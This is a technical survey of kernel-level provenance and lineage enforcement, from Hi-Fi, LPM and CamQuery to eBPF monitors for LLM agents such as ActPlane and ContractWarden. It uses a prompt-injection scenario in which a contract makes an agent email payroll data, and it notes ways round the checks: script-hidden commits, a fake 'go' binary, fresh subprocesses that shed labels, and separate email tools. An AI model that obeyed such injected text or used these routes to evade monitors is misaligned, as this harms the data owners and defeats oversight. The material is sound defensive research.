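The homework prototype was too slow to check every file a program opens, and it relied on the application to report its own actions. Reads, writes and network messages all pass through the operating system's kernel, so it can record them and also refuse them without the application's help. Researchers first used the kernel to build provenance graphs that an attacker could not evade. By 2018, they could evaluate a lineage rule during the system call it applied to.

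### Recording at the security hooks

Before the Linux kernel carries out a sensitive operation, such as opening a file, it calls a hook in the Linux Security Modules (LSM) framework, where a security module can inspect the operation and refuse it. SELinux, one such module, uses these hooks to enforce access rules that ordinary users cannot change.

In 2012, Pohly and colleagues presented Hi-Fi, a module that used the hooks to record provenance from start-up to shutdown. They coined the term "whole-system provenance" for this record. Like PASS, Hi-Fi created nodes for files and processes, but it also created them for memory, network packets and the messages that processes send one another.

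In *Trustworthy Whole-System Provenance for the Linux Kernel* (2015), Bates, Tian and colleagues pointed out two weaknesses in Hi-Fi. A machine running Hi-Fi could not also run SELinux without an outside patch, so no SELinux rules protected the recording software. Hi-Fi also marked outgoing packets with plain identifiers, which an attacker on the network could remove.

Their own system, Linux Provenance Modules (LPM), leaves the LSM hooks to SELinux and adds more than 170 hooks of its own, one directly after each LSM hook. When a program opens a file, the kernel now takes these steps:

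1. It finds the file and checks for errors.
2. It checks the ordinary file permissions.
3. It calls the LSM hook, where SELinux may refuse.
4. It calls the LPM hook, which records the event.
5. It opens the file.

Operations are recorded only after the kernel's security checks allow them, so the graph contains no refused attempts, which SELinux logs separately. The LPM hook can also refuse an operation, but only if it fails to record it, for instance because memory has run out. An attacker can therefore bring the machine to a standstill by exhausting its memory, but cannot act without being recorded.

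The hooks pass their events to a recorder, an ordinary program that builds the graph. If the kernel also captured the recorder's own writes, each write would produce another event for it to record, in an endless loop. Hi-Fi and LPM avoid this by marking the recorder as opaque, which exempts it from capture.

Bates and colleagues protected the recorder with 135 lines of SELinux policy. A security chip lets other machines verify which kernel is running, and a digital signature on each packet stops attackers from forging or removing its provenance. In a network speed test, signing each packet cut throughput from 4,490 to 482 megabits per second, but signing packets in groups of ten raised it to about 1,600.

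### The argument for completeness

A missing edge in the provenance graph can make a lineage rule allow a leak, so enforcement with LPM depends on recording every flow. Bates and colleagues inferred that LPM does so from earlier analyses of the kernel, rather than verifying it independently. Those analyses had established that an LSM hook comes before every sensitive operation on files, network buffers, messages between processes, shared memory and a few other kinds of object. An LPM hook follows every LSM hook, so no program can reach such an operation without passing an LPM hook.

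The weak point in LPM's argument is the meaning of "sensitive operation". The designers of LSM wanted to control access, for which one check at the start may be enough. A program that maps a file into its memory passes a check once and can then read and write the contents without further system calls. Pasquier and colleagues cite later work by Georget and colleagues, who analysed the kernel's source code and found that LSM needed a few more hooks to intercept all information flows. LPM's argument therefore supports the claim that LPM records every authorised access, but not that it records every flow.

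CamFlow, a later system, includes the additional hooks. It also assumes that information always flows between a process and any memory it shares, because no hook can record what the process does there. This avoids missing flows through shared memory, but it adds edges for flows that may never have happened.

### Searching a file's ancestors before it leaves

LPM's main application is a scheme for preventing data loss. Each rule consists of a set of sources, *Srcs*, and one destination, *d*, which can be a file, a network interface or a remote machine. With L(e) for the lineage of an item e, the scheme works as follows:

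*deny writing e to d* if some rule (*Srcs*, *d*) has *Srcs* ⊆ L(e)

The item must descend from every source in the set, because some data is sensitive only in combination. A company may allow employees to share a list of surnames or a list of birth dates, but not a list that joins the two. In run B, hidden text in a contract led the LLM agent to email the payroll to an outsider. The rule for that run would have `vendor.pdf` and `payroll.csv` as its sources and the outside network as its destination.

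Bates and colleagues compared this with two common methods. One, used by many commercial products, is to search outgoing files for patterns, such as the nine digits of an American social security number. They filled a file with valid numbers and compressed it with `gzip`. Spider, a pattern-matching tool from Cornell, recognised the original but not the compressed copy, whereas LPM traced the copy back to its source. An LLM agent could also evade pattern matching by writing salaries out in words.

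The second method uses SELinux's security categories as labels. A policy that treats combinations of data types differently needs a category for every subset of those types, so SELinux's default of 256 categories is enough for only eight types (2⁸ = 256). A lineage rule instead lists the sources whose combination it forbids.

The researchers built the check into a file-transfer application. Before sending a file, the application followed `WasDerivedFrom` edges back through an in-memory graph and refused to send the file if it found a restricted source. They tested the search on the record of compiling a Linux kernel, which had 6,513,398 nodes and 6,754,059 edges. They left out objects with 50 or fewer ancestors. The slowest search covered 17,696 ancestors and took 21 milliseconds.

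Pasquier and colleagues later described the scheme as querying ancestry on every network transmission, with delays "upward of 21ms". The LPM paper instead describes a check before each file transfer and gives 21 milliseconds as the worst case. That delay would hardly be noticeable to someone sending a file, but it would make a server unusable if it came before every packet.

The delay also grows as a machine runs, because the search may have to visit every ancestor, and new files descend from old ones and from processes that have read many others. The test graph came from a single compilation of about ten minutes. Bates and colleagues acknowledged that the graph of a long-lived system would be far larger, and suggested storing earlier results and removing redundant parts of the graph. Earlier work had shrunk such graphs by up to 89%. Pasquier and colleagues calculate that if the delay fell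 in proportion, the worst case would be 2.31 milliseconds, though the reduced graph would still grow as the machine ran.

The check also covers only files that pass through the application. Bates and colleagues envisioned a company whose firewall allows data out only by file transfer. If an LLM agent on such a network had an email tool with its own connection, its emails would bypass the check. LPM's kernel hooks would record the leak without stopping it.

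### CamFlow and the choice of what to record

*Practical Whole-System Provenance Capture* (2017) introduced CamFlow and explained why its predecessors had not been widely adopted. They slowed the machine too much, depended on outdated kernels, produced too much data or worked only for one system. CamFlow uses existing Linux facilities, including the LSM hooks, so it is easier to port to a new kernel than a system with 170 hooks of its own.

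A provenance system that uses the LSM hooks has to share them with other modules. The LPM team decided against this, because Linux had no standard way to resolve conflicting decisions and because provenance recorded during authorisation might describe an operation that another module then refused. CamFlow does share the hooks, and the instructions on its website are to put it last in the list of modules, presumably so that the others have decided before it records anything.

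CamFlow reduces the volume of data by letting the administrator choose what to record. It can capture the whole system or only selected files, users, programs or network addresses. For a file, there are three settings:

- `track` records flows directly into and out of the file, as well as those of any process that runs it.
- `propagate` also follows the data onward through other processes and into other files.
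- `opaque` records no interaction with the file.

For example, this command records where the payroll goes:

```
camflow --track-file payroll.csv propagate
```

Filters can leave out types of node or edge, or stop tracking from passing through them. These settings control only what enters the graph and don't block any operations, but they limit which lineage rules a monitor can apply later. With the command above, a query can trace an email back to the payroll, but it can trace the email to a supplier's contract only if the administrator has told CamFlow to follow the contract as well. CamFlow's sample configuration marks the `bash` shell's file as opaque, which may suit an experiment but needs review on a machine where an LLM agent can run shell commands.

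### Computing the verdict while the graph grows

Pasquier and colleagues write that whole-system provenance systems before CamQuery had five layers, which captured events, transported them, stored them as a graph, queried the graph and interpreted the results. A monitor built on top could evaluate an event only after it had passed through all five. CamQuery, which they presented in 2018, evaluates events at the point of capture.

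It does so by label propagation, which means copying marks such as "confidential" along edges as the kernel creates them. The monitor then reads the mark on an object instead of searching the object's past. If own(v) is the set of labels that someone has attached directly to a node v, the labels it carries are:

*labels(v) = own(v) ∪ all labels(u) for edges from u to v*

Edges here point in the direction of data flow, opposite to edges in PROV. The rule can also restrict which edge types carry a label.

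This calculation is correct only if labels(u) is final before anything copies it. If the kernel processed the edge from a process to an email before the edge from the payroll to that process, the email would receive no label, and the payroll edge would come too late to correct it. CamQuery therefore changed CamFlow to build the graph inside the kernel and publish all edges into a node before any edge out of it. CamFlow also publishes the nodes and edges along a path in the order of the path.

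Versions make this order possible. Whenever an object that has already sent information receives more, the kernel creates a new version of it, so no version receives information after sending any. The kernel can apply this rule by checking only the object's own edges, without keeping a table of the whole graph.

A CamQuery program consists of three functions written in C. The kernel calls `init` once, when it loads the query. After that, it calls `out_edge` for each edge leaving a node and `in_edge` for each edge arriving at one. Simplified, the query that Pasquier and colleagues publish for preventing data loss is:

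```
init():
    look up the label "confidential"

out_edge(node, edge):
    if edge is a read, write, send, receive, new version or clone
       and node has the label:
        add the label to edge

in_edge(edge, node):
    if edge has the label:
        add the label to node
        if node is a socket:
            return PROVENANCE_RAISE_WARNING
```

A socket is one end of a connection between programs, often over a network. A clone edge connects a process to a copy of itself that it has started, so a process cannot avoid the label by handing its work to the copy.

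The kernel keeps about 20 bytes of provenance data with each object, such as a file or a process. For files, it also saves this data on disk in the file's attributes, so a label survives a restart.

### Run B, edge by edge

To apply this query to run B, an administrator first labels the payroll file:

```
camflow --label-file payroll.csv confidential
```

Suppose that one process, P, runs the LLM agent, with the language model on the same machine. The agent reads the contract, notes this in a log file, opens the payroll and emails it through a socket S. Leaving out the edges for starting the program and opening the connection, the kernel publishes:

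| Edge | Operation | Action of the query |
|---|---|---|
| `vendor1` → `P1` | read | none, as `vendor1` has no label |
| `P1` → `log1` | write | none |
| `P1` → `P2` | new version | none |
| `payroll1` → `P2` | read | labels the edge, then `P2` |
| `P2` → `S1` | send | labels the edge, then `S1`, and returns a warning |

The third edge exists because P wrote to the log before it read the payroll, so the log entry correctly stays unlabelled. At the fifth edge, `out_edge` copies the label from `P2` to the edge. `in_edge` then copies it to `S1` and, because `S1` is a socket, returns the warning. The kernel calls both functions before it sends the email.

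Pasquier and colleagues state that a query can deny an operation, but the only return value they name is `PROVENANCE_RAISE_WARNING`. The published query therefore reports the leak but does not prevent it. To stop run B, the query would have to return a refusal instead of the warning.

The query has one label, but two are enough to express the earlier rule for run B, which required both untrusted and sensitive data in the email's lineage. `P1` acquires "untrusted" from the contract. `P2` inherits that label through the version edge and acquires "sensitive" from the payroll. `in_edge` then tests for both labels at the socket. The number of labels grows with the number of data types, not with the number of their combinations as it does for SELinux's categories.

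Many LLM agents use a model that runs on another company's servers. Such an agent has to send the payroll to the model before the model can compose the email, and this call also goes through a socket. The published query treats all sockets alike, so it raises its warning at the model call, before the email exists. It raises the same warning for legitimate tasks, such as checking the payroll for errors. To avoid these warnings, the company using the agent would have to exempt the model provider's address and accept that the kernel cannot follow the data on the provider's machines.

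The rule is still coarse with this exemption, because every later version of P inherits the label from `P2`. After one payroll read, the process can send nothing to anyone else until it ends, much as under the earlier cut-off rule. But the label also follows the data into other processes, so if P saves the payroll to `notes.txt` and another process emails that file, the query still detects it.

### Labels compared with searches of a stored graph

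Label propagation resembles taint tracking, an older technique that marks sensitive data and follows the marks through a program or a system. Pasquier and colleagues argue that CamQuery can express more than taint tracking, because a query can pass on or withhold a label at each edge depending on the edge's type, the nodes' attributes and the existing labels.

It can even evaluate the regular path queries of earlier systems. Each node then stores the states that the query's automaton can reach along paths from the source, instead of a single mark. When a new edge appears, the query advances those states by one step and adds the results to the next node. Suppose a company allows payroll data to leave only after a redaction tool has processed it. This policy needs two states, stored as the labels `raw` and `redacted`. The query passes `raw` along every edge except those leaving the tool, where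 it passes `redacted` instead, and it blocks any flow that would carry `raw` to a socket.

Against these advantages, a label contains only what the query's author decided to keep:

| | Search of the stored graph | Label propagation |
|---|---|---|
| Work for each decision | grows with the number of ancestors | reads the labels |
| Work for all other operations | stores the edges | copies labels along the edges |
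| Source labelled after someone copied it | finds the copies | misses the copies |
| New rule | can use the whole recorded past | needs labels that may not exist yet |
| Explanation of a refusal | can return the path | shows only that the label arrived |

The case in the third row can lead to a leak. If the agent copies the payroll to `notes.txt` on Monday and the administrator labels `payroll.csv` on Tuesday, the copy has no label, so an email made from it on Wednesday goes out. A search of the stored graph on Wednesday would find the path from the email back to the payroll, no matter when the label was added.

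Labels also propagate only forwards, from an object to its descendants, so a label on a homework does not change when someone writes a review of it. The label therefore cannot enforce the rule that allowed at most three reviews of a homework, which had to count the homework's descendants. CamQuery programs may keep their own global data, so a query could maintain a separate counter, but its author has to know in advance that the rule will need one.

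A company can use both methods, because CamFlow still sends the edges to a provenance store while the query runs. The labels determine whether a message may leave, and a reviewer can later use the stored graph to trace how the data reached the message. An administrator can also use the store to add missing labels. In the Monday case, the administrator could search it for every existing descendant of the payroll and label those files at the same time.

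### Five forms of query and the Sarbanes-Oxley Act

Pasquier and colleagues implemented five kinds of test on paths, each in a few dozen lines of C. They illustrate three of them with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, a US law that requires publicly traded companies to protect their financial data from tampering. The last column of the table below gives one way to evaluate each test with labels.

| Test | Example | Evaluation with labels |
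|---|---|---|
| A path leads from A to B | payroll data reaches a socket | label A and look for the label at B |
| A given node lies on every path from A to B | everything from an outside connection passes an anti-virus program before it reaches the disk | label A, stop the label at the anti-virus program and refuse if it reaches B |
| A given node lies on no path from A to B | nobody has opened the financial data in a text editor before filing | have the editor add a second label to data from A and refuse if it reaches B |
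| Two paths share no node | information about a takeover stays apart from the brokerage department | label both sides and refuse to let any node acquire both labels |
| Every node of some type on the path meets a condition | only approved activities have handled the financial data before filing | have any other activity add a second label and refuse if it reaches B |

The anti-virus example comes from elsewhere in their paper, which gives no Sarbanes-Oxley case for the second test. Their formula for that test is also looser than its description. It only requires each path to contain some node between A and B, which is true of any path longer than one edge. The anti-virus policy needs the stricter reading, in which every path contains the same node.

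The text-editor rule and the approved-activities rule are both meant to stop anyone from altering the figures between their creation and the report to the Securities and Exchange Commission. They give different results for a program that neither rule lists. Suppose an LLM agent writes a short script that rounds the revenue up. The first rule permits the filing because the script is not a text editor, but the second blocks it because nobody approved the script. The second rule is safer, but the company has to label every legitimate step, and if it forgets one program, the report is held up.

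In the takeover example, a financial analyst works for company A on its hostile bid for company B. The analyst's employer also has a brokerage department, which could profit by trading on the news. Keeping the two paths apart stops the information from passing through any file or process that both sides use, but it cannot stop the analyst from mentioning the bid in conversation.

Neither rule about the figures can show that they are correct, because an approved program leaves the same graph whether or not it adds a column correctly.

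### Why only a query inside the kernel can block

The same CamQuery code can run in the kernel, in an ordinary program on the same machine, or on another machine that receives the stream of edges. Only code running in the kernel can prevent a violation, because the kernel waits for the LSM hooks before it carries out an operation, and a query running in a hook can affect whether the operation is allowed.

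An ordinary program reads the edges from buffers, one for each processor core. The kernel writes the edges before it carries out the operation, but it doesn't wait for the program to read them. The scheduler, which shares the processors among all programs, may run the query several milliseconds later, after the email has gone. The query also adds a delay of its own. Before sorting the edges, it holds them for a set time to make sure it has collected them all from the different buffers.

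Under heavy load, the buffer can overflow and lose events. CamFlow has a command that shows how many were lost. A query in the kernel gets its edges directly from the capture code, so these losses leave gaps in the stored graph but do not affect the query's labels.

A query can do more computation outside the kernel than inside it. Pasquier and colleagues built an intrusion detector that describes each node by its attributes and the shape of the graph around it, then uses a neural network trained on normal runs to find unusual nodes. In a small trial with three known attacks, it detected 100%, 90% and 50% of the runs and raised no false alarms. They call these results preliminary and note that such detectors have not withstood a realistic attacker. While the machine compiled a Linux kernel, the query that computed the descriptions processed just over 25 million edges and used about 305 megabytes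 of memory. Doing work on that scale in every system call could make the machine unstable.

### What the check costs

For a system call *s*, Pasquier and colleagues give the total time as:

*V + n(C + Q) + mC*

V is the time the call takes on an ordinary kernel, *n* is the number of edges it adds to the graph, and *m* is the number of nodes it adds. C is the time needed to capture one node or edge, and Q is the time needed to run the query on one edge. The size of the existing graph does not appear, which is the main difference from LPM's search.

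They measured the cost on a machine with an Intel i7 processor and 32 gigabytes of memory. The last column adds a different query, which signs the graph so that nobody can alter it unnoticed:

| Operation | Ordinary kernel | With capture | With data-loss query | With graph signing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| read | 0.22 µs | 0.35 µs | 0.36 µs | 1.05 µs |
| write | 0.15 µs | 0.31 µs | 0.31 µs | 1.01 µs |
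| open and close a file | 2.04 µs | 3.21 µs | 3.28 µs | 4.00 µs |
| message through a local socket | 3.70 µs | 6.44 µs | 6.47 µs | 7.28 µs |
| compile the Linux kernel | 402 s | 411 s | 417 s | 448 s |
| Postmark | 127 s | 145 s | 146 s | 226 s |

Nearly all the extra time for a read comes from capture, and the query adds about a hundredth of a microsecond. Postmark, which simulates a busy mail server, slows by 14% with capture alone and by 15% with the query. It is a hard case because it makes 253,000 system calls a second and spends 85% of its time in the kernel. Compiling a kernel spends about 10% of its time in the running kernel and slows by around 4%.

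Pasquier and colleagues compare the query's time per call with LPM's 21 milliseconds and find that they differ by several orders of magnitude. The figures come from different machines and measure different things. LPM searched only when somebody sent a file, whereas CamQuery does a little work on every read and write, most of which lead to no message. On a machine that seldom sends anything, LPM's search could take less time in total. But CamQuery's delay at the moment of decision stays small however long the machine has been running, as a check inside a system call requires.

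The overhead rises in proportion to the number of queries. The researchers ran up to 200 copies of the data-loss query at once, which severely slowed the Postmark benchmark, though they consider hundreds of queries unrealistic. A company with many rules could put several labels into one query instead.

For each new node, graph signing computes a hash that depends on the node and its ancestors, then signs it. This slowed the Postmark benchmark by 78%, and the CamQuery paper concludes that the method is impractical at this scale. The paper leaves the protection of stored graphs as an open problem, and CamQuery assumes that some other mechanism secures the store.

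### Limits of the method

CamQuery's protection depends on the integrity of the whole kernel, because any loaded module can change kernel memory, including the labels. An attacker who gains control of the kernel can remove the "confidential" label from the payroll and send it. Security hardware can prove to another machine which kernel and queries were loaded, but Pasquier and colleagues note that nobody had yet shown how to prove that the loaded policies were being enforced correctly.

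They also exclude machines that save their state and later restore it. Suppose a rule forbids anyone who has read Coca-Cola's recipe from reading Pepsi's. A user could save the machine's state, read the first recipe, restore the saved state and read the second. The restored machine has no record of the first reading, though the user remembers it. The same problem arises when a company resets an LLM agent's virtual machine between tasks but the agent keeps its notes elsewhere.

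The data-loss query covers only explicit flows. A process that has read the payroll can signal a salary to another process by varying how long it keeps the processor busy, and the provenance graph has no edge for this.

More often, the graph contains too many edges, because CamFlow, like PASS, assumes that whatever a process reads may affect what it writes later. The LPM paper gives the clipboard as an example, since the kernel cannot tell which open file the pasted text came from. Tracking flows inside the application can reduce these false dependencies, but it adds more overhead.

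Enforcement is also limited to a single machine. A query that receives edges from several computers can detect a leak between them, but blocking it would require each kernel to apply its part of the rule and to trust the labels that arrive with a packet. This was left for future work. The order of edges on which label propagation depends had also not yet been formally proved, and the models of the recorded edges were checked by hand.

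### CamFlow's present state

According to its website, CamFlow is an actively maintained academic project whose developers test it mostly in virtual machines and lack the resources for extensive testing. The project offers ready-made packages only for Fedora, a Linux distribution. The website's section on CamQuery is marked as under construction and explains how to load a demonstration query that prints nodes and edges.

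Version 0.8.0, which CamFlow (2021) published that November, is still a kernel patch. The package host Cloudsmith lists a build for Fedora 36 with Linux 6.0.5, a kernel from late 2022. To enforce lineage rules with CamQuery today, a company might first have to adapt it to a current kernel and would then have to maintain that kernel itself.

To avoid this burden, later systems load their checks into a kernel that is already running. *Secure Namespaced Kernel Audit for Containers* presents saBPF, which audits containers this way. Containers are groups of processes that share a kernel but are otherwise isolated. The paper reports performance and security guarantees comparable to those of audit systems built into the kernel. ActPlane, a more recent system, applies lineage rules to the processes and files of LLM agents.

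## Lineage rules for the processes and files of an LLM agent

The monitor FORGE decides on tool calls, but many LLM agents have a tool that runs shell commands, and a single call to it can do almost anything. Suppose an agent writes a script, `release.sh`, that ends with `git commit`, and then runs it with the shell tool. The tool call contains only `bash release.sh`, and the commit happens in a process that the script starts, without a tool call of its own. The effects of a compiled program are even harder to see. The kernel still handles every process the script starts and every file it opens, which is why researchers returned to operating-system lineage in 2025 and 2026. *Tether* (2026) gives the same reason for basing its policy engine on system calls, pointing out that monitors working from an event history miss flows that the agent's own software does not log.

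The newer systems described here use eBPF, a Linux feature for loading small programs into a running kernel. Some of these systems only report what an LLM agent's processes did, while others can block an operation.

### Matching the model's replies to system calls

*AgentSight* (Zheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) records two streams of events. Probes in the encryption library capture, as plaintext, the messages between the LLM agent and its model. Other probes capture process, file and network events in the kernel. To find system calls that the model's replies caused, AgentSight checks whether the calling process descends from the agent, whether the call came within a window of 100 to 500 milliseconds after a reply, and whether a file name, web address or command in the reply also appears in the call. A second language model reads the combined record and judges whether it looks like an attack.

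In one test, an LLM agent had to download and build a C program. The project's README led it to a web page with a hidden instruction to send the machine's list of user accounts to an outside server. AgentSight captured 521 events and merged them into 37, and a second model flagged the agent's actions as inconsistent with its stated goal. AgentSight increased running time by an average of 2.9% on three programming tasks.

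The links between replies and system calls are guesses, of the kind Wang and colleagues call "inferred" edges. If the agent has the system's scheduler run a script at night, the script's process does not descend from the agent and starts hours after the reply. Its arguments may not match the reply either if the script works out file names as it runs. The second model also reads text that an attacker may have written. AgentSight does not block anything, and its analysis would come too late to stop a leak anyway.

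### Following files after the task has ended

Cui, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Agent-Warden*, use four fixed rules instead of guesses. The system starts by marking the LLM agent's process, and the mark then spreads:

| Event | What gains the mark |
|---|---|
| a marked process starts another process | the new process |
| a marked process writes to a file | the file |
| a process reads a marked file | the process |
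| a marked process ends | its parent |

A marked process that loads a new program keeps its mark. The rules amount to label propagation with a single label, which means "connected with the LLM agent". The label does not record which data a process has read, so it could not support the payroll rule.

The file rules let Agent-Warden follow work that continues after the agent has stopped. In the test, the agent's script wrote a temporary file, and a second command renamed it. The file kept its mark because Agent-Warden attaches the mark to the inode, the kernel's record of the file, rather than to its name. Tens of seconds after the agent's main task had ended, an unrelated monitoring script started the program `cat`, which read the file and acquired the mark. When `cat` ended, the fourth rule passed the mark to the monitoring script, which connected the script's log file to the agent. Langfuse,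 a tool that records events inside the agent's own software, recorded none of these later steps.

The fourth rule makes up for flows that Agent-Warden does not track, such as those through pipes. A pipe is a channel between two processes, and a shell script often uses one to receive a program's output. The rule therefore treats every finished process as having influenced its parent, though it may not have. If the original parent has already ended, the mark can go to `systemd`, the process that starts most services on a Linux machine. The first rule would then mark every service that `systemd` started afterwards.

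Cui and colleagues ran the test 30 times for each combination of two ways of storing marks and two machines, and all 120 runs produced the expected graph. Every run used the same scripted task, so the test shows that the rules work as designed but doesn't measure how many false connections they would create on a busy computer. The measured slowdown was between 0.2% and 3.5%. Unlike CamQuery's labels, the file marks exist only in memory, so they are lost when the machine restarts or when the kernel discards its record of a file to free space.

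Agent-Warden only reports, and its designers leave blocking to future work.

### What a check in the kernel can remember

To block an operation, the kernel has to decide while the process that requested it waits. Before the kernel loads an eBPF program, a verifier rejects any code that might loop forever or access memory it shouldn't. The program can't request more memory as it runs, and it keeps data between events in maps, which are tables in kernel memory. Within these limits, an eBPF program can read and update a few stored marks, but it is poorly suited to searching a provenance graph of unknown size.

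BPFence, Galletta's policy compiler, records a process's history as flags. Its policy against stolen login keys gives each process two. The first turns on when the process reads a private key, and the second turns on if the process connects to another machine's remote-login port while the first is on. The kernel kills the process if it tries to run a program while the second flag is on. Once on, a flag stays on until the process ends. In a test on file openings, each additional flag added about 19 nanoseconds, while working out the file's full path took about 169.

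The tables can also hold deadlines. A policy might require a process to close every file within five seconds of opening it. BPFence stores the file's identifier with the deadline, so closing a different file doesn't satisfy the requirement. No kernel event occurs when a deadline passes, so a program outside the kernel has to check for expired deadlines, and BPFence can only raise an alert. If the table fills, the kernel discards the least recently used entry, and a missed deadline could then go unnoticed.

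BPFence copies a process's flags to the processes it starts, but not to the files it writes. One process could read the key and save a copy, and an unrelated process whose flags are both still off could then use that copy. Galletta lists tracking data flow between processes as future work.

### From written instructions to ActPlane rules

ActPlane attaches labels to files as well as processes, and can refuse operations. Its designers began with the rules that software projects already write for LLM agents, usually in files named `CLAUDE.md` or `AGENTS.md`. In *ActPlane*, Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026) collected 84 such files from 64 popular projects and used language models to divide them into 2,116 statements. Of these, 1,361 were policies, which required, prohibited or set conditions on an action. People checked a sample of 100 statements.

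| What a check would need | Share of policies | Example |
|---|---|---|
| the meaning of what the agent writes or thinks | 17% | explain your reasoning before making changes |
| the contents of a file | 38% | prefer `const` over `let` |
| one operation | 29% | never push to the main branch |
| several operations | 16% | run all tests before committing |

ActPlane covers the last two rows, which contain 607 policies, or 45% of the total. Policies that involve several operations are a minority, but 81% of the projects have at least one. Of these policies, 95% also depend on facts that their wording leaves out. For example, "Run all tests" does not name the command that runs them.

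The designers therefore let an LLM agent translate the sentences, since it can read the project and find the command. It writes rules in a small language in which every rule names an operation, the labels that make the rule apply, any exception, and a reason. A rule has one of three effects:

- `block` refuses the operation before it happens.
- `kill` ends the process just after the operation.
- `notify` lets the operation proceed and sends the agent a message.

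To block operations, ActPlane needs BPF to be in the kernel's list of active security modules, and its loader includes a test for this.

### A commit that the kernel stops

The following rule adapts one that Zheng and colleagues took from a real project written in the language Go:

```
source CODER = exec "claude"
rule no-untested-commit:
  kill exec "git" "commit"
  if CODER unless after exec "go" "test" exits 0
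    since write "**/*.go"
  because "The tests must pass first."
```

The first line gives the label `CODER` to any process that runs `claude`, Anthropic's coding agent. The rule applies when a process with that label starts `git commit`. The exception requires that `go test` exited with code 0, which usually means success, and that no Go file has changed since.

A compiler turns the rule into a table for the kernel, and the name and the reason stay outside. The kernel stores the labels of each process, file and network address as 64 bits, one bit for each label. When information passes from one object to another, it combines their labels with a single OR operation. If the agent hides the commit in `release.sh`, the events are:

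| Event | Effect |
|---|---|
| `claude` starts | its process receives `CODER` |
| it changes `main.go` | any earlier test result no longer counts |
| it runs `go test`, which exits with code 1 | the exception still does not apply |
| it runs `bash release.sh` | the `bash` process inherits `CODER` |
| `bash` starts `git commit` | `git` inherits `CODER`, the rule matches and the kernel kills `git` |

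`kill` acts after the operation, but the operation here is the start of `git`, so the process dies before it can record the commit. The kernel reports the rule's number, and a program outside the kernel adds the reason and passes the message to the LLM agent. A sample message in ActPlane's documentation names the killed process and gives the reason: "no git under the agent; use the review workflow". In the Go project, the agent would learn that it has to run the tests, and once they pass, the same script can commit.

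The label part of this rule is a lineage rule because it depends on whether `git` descends from `claude`. The exception concerns the order of events and does not check what the tests covered, so running `go test` on one small package would satisfy it. The rule also matches programs by name. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that an agent could avoid the rule with a Git program of its own, and a fake program called `go` that only exits with code 0 would presumably satisfy the exception.

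Rules about data use the same labels. For run B, in which hidden text in a contract led the LLM agent to email the payroll to an outsider, a company could write roughly this:

```
source OUTSIDE = file "/work/vendor.pdf"
source PAYROLL = file "/work/payroll.csv"
rule no-payroll-out:
  block connect endpoint "*" if OUTSIDE and PAYROLL
  because "This process has payroll data and an outside document."
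```

Once the process has read both files, it cannot open a new connection, and neither can a process that reads a copy the first one saved. If the language model runs elsewhere, the company would have to exempt its address, as with CamQuery.

### Who may change the rules

Because an LLM agent could write weak rules for itself, ActPlane separates the agent's rules from those that a privileged program loads before the agent starts. The agent may add restrictions for itself and the processes it starts, but the kernel rejects any change that removes or weakens an inherited rule. If an injected instruction takes over the agent, the rules loaded before it started still hold, but the agent's own rules only help when it is trying to comply.

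Labels are normally permanent. If a process has collected too many, ActPlane's remedy is to start a fresh subprocess, which clears the inherited labels. But the rule in the worked example caught `git` only because subprocesses inherit labels. According to the published description, inherited safety labels can't be removed, but there is no explanation of how the kernel tells a permitted fresh start from an attempt to escape. A company relying on the payroll rule would need to test whether a process could escape it by starting a fresh subprocess.

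### How well the translated rules worked

An LLM agent translated all 607 policies into rules that the compiler accepted, and only two needed a second attempt. The average cost was under three cents per policy. But a rule that compiles can still have the wrong meaning. Two thirds of the clauses only notify, and 95 of the policies label files as sources, so rules like the payroll one make up a small part of the projects' policies.

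To test the rules in action, Zheng and colleagues chose 38 of them and generated five runs for each, two that obeyed the rule and three that broke it. The violations were either direct tool calls, scripts, or effects hidden inside a harmless-looking file. They compared ActPlane with a language model that judged each tool call, with text patterns on tool calls, and with FIDES, which tracks labels at the level of tool calls. They also tested ActPlane without its explanations:

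| System | Violations handled (of 114) | Permitted runs left alone (of 76) | Correct overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| language model as filter | 44 | 48 | 48.4% |
| text patterns | 38 | 48 | 45.3% |
| FIDES | 41 | 52 | 48.9% |
| ActPlane without explanations | 27 | 75 | 53.7% |
| ActPlane | 86 | 58 | 75.8% |

The three systems that monitor tool calls missed nearly all the hidden violations. The second column counts violations that a language model judged to be handled, meaning that the agent learned of the problem and tried to comply, rather than operations that were blocked. ActPlane detected about as many violations without explanations (75.4%) as with them (77.2%), so most of the difference between its two scores comes from what the agent did after the refusal. The agent complied in 31.4% of the detected cases when it received only a generic error, compared with 97.7% when it received a reason.

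ActPlane also intervened wrongly in 18 of the 76 permitted runs. Zheng and colleagues attribute 17 of these errors to overly broad translations. When they showed the translating agent the evidence from the 28 missed violations and let it revise the rules once, ActPlane handled 26 of those violations. They tested the revised rules on the same runs, so the gain on new violations may be smaller.

A second experiment used OpenAgentSafety, a set of 361 tasks that require the agent to do something harmful, such as stealing passwords. Without ActPlane, the agent did the harmful thing in 106 tasks. ActPlane prevented 78 of these, or 74%, and also intervened in 16% of the tasks that had been safe without it. The program that wrote the rules read only the task description, where the harmful request often appears in plain words. The experiment therefore gives little evidence about prompt injection,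 as in run B, where the user's request is harmless and the harm comes from a document that the agent opens later. In some of the 28 failures, the agent sent harmful chat messages, which appear in the kernel only as ordinary network traffic. In others, it produced harmful file contents or changed data inside a separate service.

With 32 rules loaded, ActPlane slowed a replay of an agent's tool calls by 1.9% and a Linux kernel compilation by 6.5%. No rule fired in these tests, so these figures exclude any slowdown from handling violations.

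An independent test found larger gaps in coverage. *guardscope* (2026), which measures the actions a control actually checks, ran ActPlane with the agent framework Pi. ActPlane checked and allowed six actions, killed one, and let eight take effect unchecked. According to *guardscope*, a kernel control could in principle observe all but one kind of action in the test. Most of the gap therefore came from where the checks were placed in this installation, and more hooks could narrow it.

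### Assets that a person has authorised

ContractWarden avoids the translation problem by supporting far fewer rules. Cui, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *ContractWarden*, have a person list the files and directories that need protection. For each task, a language model proposes one of three settings for every item, and the person makes the final choice:

- `allow` adds no restriction.
- `deny` refuses access to the item.
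- `no_egress` lets processes read the item, but any process that does so loses access to the outside network.

A privileged program starts the LLM agent's process but holds it until the kernel has the settings, so that the agent can't read a file before its restrictions apply. The network restriction then spreads through files, pipes and local sockets. Unlike Agent-Warden, ContractWarden does not pass a restriction to the parent when a process ends. A false connection here could cut a program off from the network even though it never touched the data, whereas in a report it would waste an analyst's time.

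The timing of the network check matters for run B, because an LLM agent might connect to a mail server, read the payroll and then send it over the open connection. The ActPlane rule above checks only new connections, so it would miss this. ContractWarden checks again whenever a process sends data, so it would refuse the email.

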